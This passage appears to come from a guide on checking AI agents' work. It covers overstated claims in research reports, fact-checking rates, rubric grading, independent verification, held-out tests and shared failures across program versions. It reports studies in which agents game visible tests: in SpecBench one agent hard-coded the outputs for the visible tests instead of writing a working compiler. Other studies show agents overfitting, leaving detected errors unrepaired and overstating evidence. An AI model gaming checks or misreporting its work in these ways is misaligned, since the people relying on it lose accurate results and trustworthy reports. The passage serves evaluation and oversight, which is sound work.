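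Exaggerations like the one about Osei's study are common even in recent systems. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call it *smoothing* when a report draws a conclusion that the cited evidence partly supports, but states it more strongly or broadly than the evidence allows. They extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven systems and had a model score each from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23–32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research.

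These scores involve a good deal of judgment. Two people who scored the same 73 claims gave identical scores only 58% of the time, and one of them agreed with the judge on 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more. The differences between systems are large enough to take seriously, but a person should look at any claim before rejecting it.

One likely cause is that the agents hardly read their sources. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They relied mostly on extracts from search results. Luna's extracts were typically under 600 characters long, and a study's limitations often appear further into the document. Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.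 Providing only the documents or only the instruction helped less.

Anyone checking by hand can use the same researchers' method of reading each source twice, first for passages that support the claim and then for passages that limit or contradict it. In Osei's study, a checker would find the rise in lending on the first reading and the longer opening hours on the second.

### Figures and conclusions

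The £12,000 and the £9,000 match the library's accounts. That leaves £3,000, which is 25% of the income, not 15%. A spreadsheet or a short program is better for this calculation than a language model. Duan, Nwanganga and Wang (2026) built *CODE-GEN*, a system in which one model writes programming questions and another checks them. They gave both models a calculator because language models often get multi-step arithmetic wrong.

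Recomputing also catches figures that are right but badly labelled. Onweller and colleagues report that citation accuracy "drops by approximately 42% on average" as agents do more searching. In their data, it fell from 79% to 17% for one model and from 80% to 58% for the other. These falls of 62 and 22 percentage points average 42 points, but relative to the starting values they are about 79% and 28%, which average 53%.

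To test the conclusion, the checker can assume that every claim before it is true and try to describe a situation in which the conclusion is still false. Suppose Brandt really had found that most borrowers who owe money stay away. If the library stops charging new fines but still demands the old ones, those borrowers owe as much as before and have no more reason to return. The conclusion needs another step, cancelling existing debts, and nobody has worked out what that would cost.

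Singha Roy and colleagues found a similar gap in a report on making AI models run faster. The report cited three techniques that each save computing time in some settings, and concluded that using all three together *ensures* that even very large models stay fast. No cited source had tested the combination. Each premise had a citation, so a checker who went through the citations one by one could have missed that the conclusion had none.

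### Finding what was left out

A library in the next town abolished fines, and the waiting time for popular books doubled, but the agent's paragraph doesn't mention this. A checker could correct all eight of the paragraph's claims and still not find out, because the checks would give the same results if it had never happened. In Melchior's terms, claim-by-claim checking is insensitive to omissions.

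Going back to the cited sources can turn up a limitation the writer ignored, like Osei's opening hours, but not a study the writer never cited. The checker therefore needs a list of what a complete answer should contain, and the list has to come from somewhere other than the text.

One way to find what a report leaves out is to list what it should cover before reading it. If the report is about abolishing library fines, someone who has waited for a popular novel might list the effect on waiting times. Another way is to search for evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as libraries that abolished fines and regretted it. *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, suggests asking a model in a fresh session what important considerations the work leaves out. Its answers are only leads, and they need checking too.

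Published surveys of a field are a good source for such lists. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a collection of 21,400 research questions, each with a list of seven or eight things a good answer should include. Much of each list comes from survey articles by experts. A survey can't include results published after it, so the checker should also search for newer work. No search can prove that nothing is missing, but the checker can record where they looked.

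### How well fact-checkers do

Comparing claims only with their cited sources also misses claims without citations and sources that are outdated or cherry-picked. Huang and colleagues therefore checked claims against the wider scientific literature, which proved hard even for specialists. They asked researchers with PhD-level training to check AI reports in their own fields and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Huang's team had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so if claims were scored simply as supported or not, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists' lower score means that they accepted many false claims.

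The specialists did much better at judging someone else's evidence. Over three further rounds, they saw the verdicts and reasons of increasingly capable AI checkers and could change their own answers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same claims again.

Huang and colleagues then ran automated checkers on 621 claims, including the hidden ones. Four older fact-checkers, which compare short statements with extracts from search results, were right 52% to 59% of the time. They often rejected true claims because the search didn't return the right extract. Two general research agents scored about 69%, but one accepted nearly every supported claim along with many unsupported ones on the same topic. The group's own agent, which reads the documents and asks follow-up questions about details, scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The comparison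 favours this agent somewhat, because its earlier verdicts had helped the specialists revise the answer key.

With GPT-4.1, this agent cost $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. Few people will pay that for every report, so most have to choose which claims to check. *Checking AI Output* recommends verifying the 20 to 30 per cent of citations that the main argument depends on and spot-checking the rest.

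### Grading by rubric

Some requirements, such as covering the main options or answering the question asked, apply to the whole document and not to any one claim. Evaluators often check these with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that they score separately.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. One person drafted the task and its criteria, a second worked with the first to improve them, and a third reviewed the result. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction marks it as mandatory. Negative weights are for faults that a good answer should avoid. The score is

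$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $m_i$ is 1 if the document meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The bottom line adds up only the positive weights.

Here is how two briefs for the library might score:

| Criterion | Weight | Brief A | Brief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct net income from fines | 5 | met | met |
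| Explains what happens to existing debts | 4 | partly met | met |
| Reports evidence about waiting times | 3 | not met | met |
| Cites a source that does not exist | −5 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **7/12** | **7/12** |

Brief A is honest but incomplete, and Brief B is thorough but has an invented source. Both score 58%. A score like this can help rank systems, but it is a poor way to decide whether to accept a document, because good points cancel out serious faults. That decision requires treating each mandatory criterion as a separate pass/fail condition.

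Grading hundreds of criteria by hand is slow, so Sharma and colleagues tried three models as graders and compared them with nine human experts. They measured agreement with macro F1, which scores how well a model's verdicts match the experts' for each type of verdict, then averages those scores. A perfect match scores 1. The models scored 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partly met" was also allowed. Some of that drop is expected because a third option adds ways to disagree. Even so, the drop suggests splitting a criterion that documents often partly meet into two yes-or-no questions.

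The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Adding short examples raised it by 0.01 to 0.04. Having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 0.2, perhaps because the longer versions no longer meant quite the same thing.

### What graders judge worst

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared a model grader with experts on separate qualities of research reports. When the model and the experts judged the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation helped at all. The model was usually more lenient. When they compared two reports, they agreed 58% to 60% of the time on which covered the necessary points better, and 43% to 55% of the time on which stayed closer to the question. These comparisons allowed ties, so the figures aren't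 strictly comparable, and only five experts took part. Two experts agreed only 55% of the time on which of two reports they preferred overall, so it isn't clear which judgments a perfect grader would have to match.

Duan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when six programming teachers reviewed 288 multiple-choice questions that *CODE-GEN* had written and checked. The checking model, which had tools to run the code and do the arithmetic, wrongly accepted at most 3.1% of questions on criteria such as whether the code was valid and whether the marked answer was correct. But it wrongly accepted 15.6% on whether the incorrect options were plausible and reflected real student mistakes.

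That second figure is a share of all the questions, so it understates how often the model missed the bad ones. The model correctly accepted another 79.9%, so it correctly rejected at most 4.5%. It therefore caught at most 22% of the questions whose incorrect options the teachers thought poor. The true figure may be lower, since the teachers saw the model's verdict before giving their own and may sometimes have gone along with it.

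Often a vague criterion can be replaced, at least in part, by one that a checker can test:

| Vague criterion | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| The brief is well sourced | Every source exists, and the checker can point to the passage that supports each claim |
| The figures are reliable | Someone else gets the same figures from the library's accounts |
| The brief is balanced | It reports every study on an agreed list that found a drawback to abolishing fines |
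| The brief is complete | It covers existing debts, waiting times and the cost of collecting fines |

The replacements are narrower than the originals. A brief could mention every study with a drawback but bury them all in one sentence at the end, and somebody would have to judge whether that is fair. Somebody also has to decide whether one branch's experience is enough to act on, and whether getting borrowers back is worth a longer wait for popular books. The library's staff can ask for better evidence on both questions, but they can't look up the answers.

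## Keeping the checks separate from the agent that did the work

The library could ask the agent that wrote its paragraph to check it. The agent might well correct the 15%, but if it misread Osei's study while writing, it could easily misread it again while checking. Engineers who build software for submarines and spacecraft dealt with this problem long before there were AI agents by having someone else do the checking.

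### Three kinds of independence

Engineers call this *independent verification and validation*. The 2004 standard from IEEE divides the independence into three kinds. (IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition.)

- *Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools, or test any shared ones first, because a fault in a shared tool could hide a fault in the software.
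- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when. It reports its findings to the developers and to the programme's managers at the same time, and doesn't need the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence* means that the developers' organisation doesn't control the checkers' budget, so it can't cut the checking short by moving the money elsewhere.

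A team can have one kind of independence without another. National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a report on the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. It was not financially independent, because some of its money came from the programme. The US Navy went further with its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and a separate one check it.

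Full independence is expensive and slow, and organisations reserve it for work where failure would have severe consequences. NASA's *SWE-141* requires it for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion and for certain other high-risk missions. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the further the checkers are from the daily work, the longer their findings take to reach the developers. A developer's own staff can check faster because they already know the system, but IEEE warns that they may share the assumptions that hid an error from their colleagues, and that they face pressure from those colleagues.

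Sion and April adapt all three kinds to agents:

| Kind | Between organisations | Between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | the checkers took no part in the development | the checker has not seen the producer's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may be a different model |
| Managerial | a separate organisation decides what to check and when | the process that runs the producer cannot start, configure or stop the checker |
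| Financial | a separate organisation controls the budget | the checker's goal does not depend on the producer's success |

The last row changes the most. An agent has no budget to protect, but a checker told to get the release out has the same incentive as the producer. By these standards, a coding agent that starts a second agent to check its work gets very little independence, because the first agent writes the second one's instructions, decides which files it sees and can ignore its findings.

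Sion and April also forbid the checker from repairing anything. A checker that fixes the faults it finds becomes a second producer, and then someone has to check its repairs.

Most of the experiments so far deal with technical independence and with what the producer and the checker each get to see. A checker that sees the producer's work can repeat its mistakes, and a producer can tailor the work to pass the checks if it sees them.

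### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the first kind of leak in *On the risk of coding before testing*. To get faulty programs, they had five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) write ten solutions to each task in three public collections of Python exercises. They kept solutions that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong output, and discarded any that failed more than half of the collection's tests. If a task still had several faulty solutions, they used the one that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining faults were fairly subtle.

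The models then wrote tests in two ways. In the first, the earlier conversation made it look as if the model had just written the faulty program, and the user asked it for tests. In the second, the model saw only the task description, in a new session. A set of tests counted as detecting the fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. All five models detected more faults without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

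The researchers also tried giving the models the code in a new session, so that nothing suggested they had written it themselves, but this didn't help. The models detected 13.2 points less with both the description and the code than with the description alone, and 15.1 points less with only the code. Adding the description to the code therefore raised detection by only about 2 points.

The problem seems to be the results that the tests expected. The researchers counted how often a test *triggered* a fault by using an input for which the faulty program and a correct one gave different outputs. Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Many of the other tests must therefore have triggered a fault but expected the wrong answer. For the first bill-splitter, such a test would use a party of three and copy the expected shares from what the code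 does.

Three common prompting techniques made no difference: having the model summarise the code before writing tests, reason step by step about what to test, or question and correct its first draft. Detection stayed 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone, probably because the model could still see the faulty code. A summary of faulty code describes the fault as if it were the intended behaviour. Self-questioning produced the most tests, almost twice as many for Claude Haiku 4.5 as the description alone, but extra tests don't help if their expected results are wrong. Line coverage was about the same with and without the code, so it doesn't explain the difference in detection.

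Even a vague description was a better basis for tests than the code. For one of the collections, Konstantinou and colleagues used descriptions that other researchers had deliberately weakened in three ways. Tests written from these caught 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code together.

Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers used only the hardest faults to find, from tasks that a model had already got wrong. The 25% rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for ordinary work. The tasks were also short exercises, and none of the five models was a leading one. The comparison between 14% and 25% is more informative, because the same models wrote both sets of tests for the same faults.

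### What a new session changes

People often suggest starting a new session when a model has to check its own work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this for checks done by reading. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were planted errors.

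A reviewer in a new session, who saw only the finished work, scored 28.6%. A review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%.

The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for new sessions. Song later found that this advantage came from the first of three runs and withdrew most of the claim. Song also had to discard one of the other runs because nobody could tell whether its reviews had taken place as recorded. The same agent session both ran the experiment and wrote up the results, without keeping the reviewers' raw output, and 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files.

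Both studies suggest that starting a new session does little if the checker still starts from the producer's work. Making the checker decide what the right answer is before it sees the producer's answer seems to help.

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to documents to create practice tasks in finance, law and other fields. One agent writes an analysis based on quoted passages, for example on whether a bank's growing reserve for bad loans means its loans have become riskier. A second agent gets the question, the passages and a list of the figures and judgments required, but has to work out their values itself. A third compares the two analyses and traces each difference to its cause. The comparison exposed a defect in the original task in 5.9% of the finance cases and 16.2% of the legal ones.

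In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues had a model write 50 finance tasks, with answers, directly from the sources. Sixteen of the tasks were defective. A reviewer found 12 of these by comparing the answers with the sources, but the other four were found only when another agent worked out the answers again.

To check the library's 15% this way, someone would give a second agent the accounts and ask what share of the income from fines remains after costs, without mentioning the first agent's answer.

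The second agent still depends on someone else's selection of passages. In one banking task, the two analyses agreed, but the answer key rejected another answer that a permitted source clearly supported. The second agent had never seen that source. Similarly, an agent given only Brandt's survey, Osei's study and the accounts would not learn about the longer waiting times in the next town.

### Sion and April's experiment

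Sion and April tested a separate checker on larger programs, and registered their two main hypotheses before the main runs. They used three small services: one that stores documents and takes payments, one that books rooms and one that lends equipment. Each had a specification with ten requirements, a correct reference program, a few tests visible to the builder and a larger hidden suite. Another 46 versions each contained one planted fault, and all of them passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The researchers wrote the first service and its faults themselves. Models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the other two, so that the faults would not all reflect what the researchers expected to find.

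Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The same model then acted as the checker, in a fresh context and in two stages. In the first stage, it wrote tests from the specification alone and could not change them afterwards. In the second, it read the program and could add tests, with help from up to six altered versions of the program that its existing tests had missed. In another condition, GPT-5.5 did the checking. The percentages are the shares of planted faults that each set of tests detected, over five runs:

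| Service | Planted faults | Builder's own tests | Same model, fresh context | Another provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 14 | 77.1% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Room booking | 17 | 84.7% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Equipment loans | 15 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| **Average of the services** | | **85.1%** | **95.4%** | **85.1%** |

The fresh checker did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. If neither were really better, a result this lopsided would come up less than 1% of the time. The two did equally well on equipment loans, where both detected the same 14 faults in every run.

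The faults that separated the builder from the fresh checker involved subtle rules that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For instance, the payment service has to recognise a retried payment so that it doesn't charge the customer twice, even if the customer has logged out and back in. The builder programmed this correctly every time, but its tests never caught a planted version that failed to recognise the retry after the login session changed. They also never caught a similar fault in how the service pages through documents. The fresh checker caught these two faults in six of ten attempts.

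Most of its detections did not depend on reading the program. Over all the runs, 186 faults were caught by tests from both stages, 27 only by the tests written from the specification, and 7 only by the later tests.

One result seems to conflict with the work by Konstantinou and colleagues. A checker who read the specification and the program together from the start detected 93.7% of the faults, slightly more than the 90.6% for one who saw only the specification. This is probably because all 15 of the builder's programs were correct, at least according to the hidden tests, and a checker can't pick up a mistake from a correct program. Somebody deciding whether to accept a program doesn't yet know whether it is correct, so it is safer to write the first tests without looking at it.

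Reading the program first may also have made Claude less likely to ask about gaps in the specification. The specification for documents and payments deliberately left some points open, including whether the key that identifies a payment may be empty. Claude asked about this in eight of the ten runs in which it started from the specification alone, and never when it had the program as well. Perhaps it didn't ask because the program had already settled the question. That can't fully explain when a model asks, because GPT-5.5 never did, although it also started from the specification.

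GPT-5.5 detected no more than the builder's own tests did. Sion and April tried only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been weaker at this task.

The agent's programs were all correct, so the experiment also can't show whether the fresh checker would have stopped a faulty one. The checker did write stronger tests, which would be useful if someone later changed the program and broke it.

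### Correct programs that failed

The fresh checker's tests were stronger, but they would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs if a single failed test were enough to block a release. The builder's own tests would have blocked none.

Most of this was the researchers' fault. Their *harness*, the program that runs the tests, called every test without arguments, so any test designed to run on a list of inputs crashed, whatever program it was testing. Of the 323 tests from the checkers that failed on the correct reference programs, 282 failed for this reason. In one run, the builder pointed out that the tests had been "called without their arguments" and left its program unchanged.

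After correcting the harness, Sion and April scored the same tests again. The fresh checker would still have blocked 8 of the 15 programs, even though only 0.7% of its tests were really wrong. Most of the wrong tests in the study demanded something that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the computer cannot encode. A small error rate adds up when every test has to pass. If a suite has 100 tests and each independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

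$$1 - 0.993^{100} \approx 0.50.$$

A person who can see which tests failed and why the producer disputes them can resolve such cases quickly, but an automatic rule that only blocks the release can't. Sion and April also recommend that a harness reject any test it cannot run instead of reporting it as a failure. The IEEE standard's requirement to test shared tools before relying on them addresses the same danger, although it is aimed at tools that hide faults, whereas this tool reported faults that didn't exist.

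### When the producer can see the tests

In that experiment, the builder could see a few tests, and its programs passed the hidden ones too. Showing a strong model some of the tests apparently did no harm when the services were small and had precise specifications.

An agent usually stops working once the tests it can see pass, so those tests risk becoming its target. If the friends' agent has tests only for parties of two, four and five, it can stop at the original bill-splitter, which passes them all. The agent hasn't cheated, but passing those tests is poor evidence that the code is correct, because the agent kept working until they passed.

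*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 30 much larger tasks. Their reference versions ranged from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating-system kernel. As they worked, the agents could run a visible test suite in which each test covered one feature. The held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests separately checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification already required these combinations, so a program that met it would pass both suites.

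The researchers subtracted the held-out pass rate from the visible one. Nearly all the agents had almost perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores differed widely. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding program chose which versions to develop further. Weaker models generally had larger gaps, although their visible scores were about as good.

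Larger programs also tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. This figure describes the worst runs, not the typical one. The fit is loose, and length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

### Gaming or honest failure?

Zhao and colleagues call the gap *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The term suggests cheating, and some did occur. In one run, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler delivered a program that only stored the right outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones,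 but the search kept the version with the higher visible score.

But when the researchers examined programs by hand, such cases were rare. Far more often, the agent had written each feature as a separate piece that worked by itself but couldn't share information with the others. In one database, the code for grouping rows didn't recognise columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate.

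The held-out tests are also harder, because combining three features is more difficult than handling one. An agent that had never seen any tests would probably also do worse on them, but the study did not include one for comparison. The gap therefore reflects both the effect of visible tests and the greater difficulty of the held-out ones.

The researchers tried to close the gap by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite, and the results gave some idea of how much each cause contributes. For the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once it had a reason to. (The held-out suite for the database has only 11 tests, so a single test is worth 9 points.) For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it barely changed, which looks more like honest failure.

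A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built outside the study, under human supervision, also did worse on held-out tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible compiler tests in *SpecBench* but 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of its failures were programs with errors in them, which it should have refused to compile. Its developers had used a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs, and it passed them all. That collection contains only valid programs, so the compiler could pass every test without being able to reject invalid ones.

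The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to accept a program, because the program fails in use either way. But the cause does affect what to do next. Hiding the tests guards against an agent that writes code just to pass them, but it won't help an agent that can't make the features work together.

Letting the agent keep trying may not help either. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured each program's speed by itself, but the real aim was to speed up the training of whole AI models that used it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points.

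The researchers also asked the agents to review their work for signs of gaming whenever the visible score improved. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. But when they tried this on a set of optimisation problems, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Asking an agent to check its own work is evidently no substitute for a check that it can't see.

Like *SpecBench*, *AgentSWE* (2026) found such gaps when it had coding agents build or improve other AI agents. The coding agents fitted their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs on one kind of task and in 13 of the 33 completed runs on another. One agent they delivered scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the held-out ones.

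### Held-out checks and what they cost

A *held-out check* is one that the producer never sees. The friends could show the agent their tests for two, four and five people and keep the ones for three and seven to themselves.

Hidden checks are still necessary when the agent has been told about them. In one experiment for *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents developed software for recordings of Quran recitation. The researchers told them about the held-out set and said that memorising the visible examples would not help. In three runs by Claude, the error score was still 1.6 to 2 times as high on the held-out examples as on the visible ones. Any method that fits examples does somewhat worse on new ones, so this doesn't show that Claude was gaming the score. But anyone who saw only the visible score would have thought the software considerably better than it was.

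Hiding every test can also make an agent's work worse. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents carried out a series of requests on the same program. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 improved their results by 4 to 5 percentage points when they could see the tests for earlier requests. Those tests showed when a change broke something that used to work, and they also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. Catching breakage is a good reason to leave old tests visible, but the names and conventions belong in the specification, because an agent shouldn't need the tests to learn them.

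In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents for a library, which is code that other programs can use. The agents built too little of it when they couldn't see the tests, and when they could, they passed the tests but left the library unused or missing altogether. More tests of the same kind might not reveal this, because the tested behaviour is there. Disabling the library, which is the simplest kind of planted fault, and rerunning the tests would reveal it, because tests that should fail would still pass.

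Held-out tests also have to stay within the specification. In a pilot by Sion and April, the builder solved 19 of 20 small tasks. The held-out tests for the remaining task required a particular result for a negative number, which the instructions never mentioned. The producer can't object in advance to a test it can't see, so someone else has to compare each held-out test with the specification.

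### Returning counterexamples

When a held-out check fails, the producer has to learn something about the failure in order to fix it. "Rejected" is too little, and handing over the tests would turn them into visible ones. Sion and April return a *counterexample*, which consists of the input, what the program did with it and the condition that it broke. For the bill-splitter, it might read:

```
Input      1,000 cents, 3 people
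Result     333, 333, 333
Condition  The shares add up to the total.
```

The producer doesn't get the test's code, the other inputs or a suggested repair. It may reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification, which is how the builder came to complain about the harness. After each repair, the checker runs all its tests again, because a repair can break something else. The exchange ends after a fixed number of rounds (three in the experiment), and the final report lists any conditions the program still breaks.

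Showing a model specific cases where its answer fails can help it considerably. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) tested whether models could work out a rule for which strings of text belong to a set. On the most complex rules in one collection, models succeeded 3.2% of the time with randomly chosen examples and 23.8% of the time with counterexamples to their earlier attempts. When they also worked as agents, they succeeded 38.1% of the time.

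But a producer that knows about a fault doesn't always fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They checked their own work 99.5% of the time but missed many wrong results and repaired only about half of the errors they detected. In eight of one model's ten runs for *AgentSWE*, feedback during development identified a broken requirement, but the finished work still broke it. The checker therefore has to test the repair too, preferably on inputs that the producer hasn't seen.

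### How a held-out set wears out

Each counterexample shown to the producer reveals part of the held-out set. Once the producer knows that a test splits a 1,000-cent bill among three people, it may correct the division, or it may handle only that one bill correctly. It would pass the original test either way, so that test is now a visible test.

Repeated attempts weaken the check even if the producer learns nothing except whether it passed. Suppose a held-out suite misses 10% of faulty programs, and an agent submits 20 versions, all of them faulty in unrelated ways. The probability that at least one gets through is

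$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Real versions resemble one another, and some of the later ones may be correct, so the true figure would be different. Mayo describes the same problem in a company that tests 20 useless remedies and publishes the one that seemed to work. It also occurs when someone has an agent write 20 versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score. Part of that version's lead is probably luck, so its score needs to be confirmed on other tests.

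Some checks stay useful longer than others. A list of fixed answers becomes less useful each time an answer leaks. The bill-splitter's four conditions can be public from the start, because the agent can make the shares add up to the total for any bill only by writing a function that adds them up correctly. The checker needs to hide only the test bills and can generate new ones for each round.

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for text-matching patterns. The checker returns up to four failures from a hidden set. A pattern can pass a limited set without being right, so when the agent's pattern passes the whole set, the checker searches another pool for strings on which that pattern and the correct one give different results.

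For work that matters, the checker can also hold back some tests and run them once, on the version someone intends to accept. If that version fails and the producer learns why, the checker needs a new set of held-back tests for the next version.

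## Using the same or a different model as the checker

A checker helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the producer's, and even a fully separate checker can make the same mistakes. For example, a second model that works only from the friends' request may misread "evenly" as the first agent did and accept 333, 333, 333.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share $p$ of faulty programs. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share $p^2$. If their misses have a correlation of $r$, both miss

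$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

This follows from the definition of correlation. Score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the share that both miss, minus $p^2$. Each score has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and dividing the covariance by that variance gives $r$. Here is what happens to 100 faulty programs when each checker misses 20 of them:

| Correlation | Both miss | The second catches, of the 20 that the first missed |
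|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The same arithmetic applies when someone tests a program by comparing it with a second one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and a colleague proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some engineers also wanted to test software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever the two agreed.

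Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, which the researchers had rewritten to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

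Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect only about 126 joint failures, given how often each one failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its results. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a line. This mistake made one program fail on 37 inputs and another on 231, including the same 37. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different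 people to the same mistake. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the more random mistakes first, so the shared ones are more likely to remain.

Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One criticism was that the student programmers had followed a process too casual to count as N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, treats rules for isolating the teams and explicit requirements for diversity as part of the method. Knight and Leveson replied that they had isolated their programmers in the same way, and that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

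The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that they found no sign that UCLA had tested for independence. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, and prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

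The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on whether program versions fail independently. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also found that they didn't fail independently. Knight and Leveson never claimed that multiple versions are useless, but they objected to relying on them for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years) that American regulators allow for critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

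### The experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 23 models, five coding agents and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed 200 tests. When run on a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

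Many of these programs made the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is enormous. Using a different agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agents and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

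Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct a fault that most of the programs in the group share.
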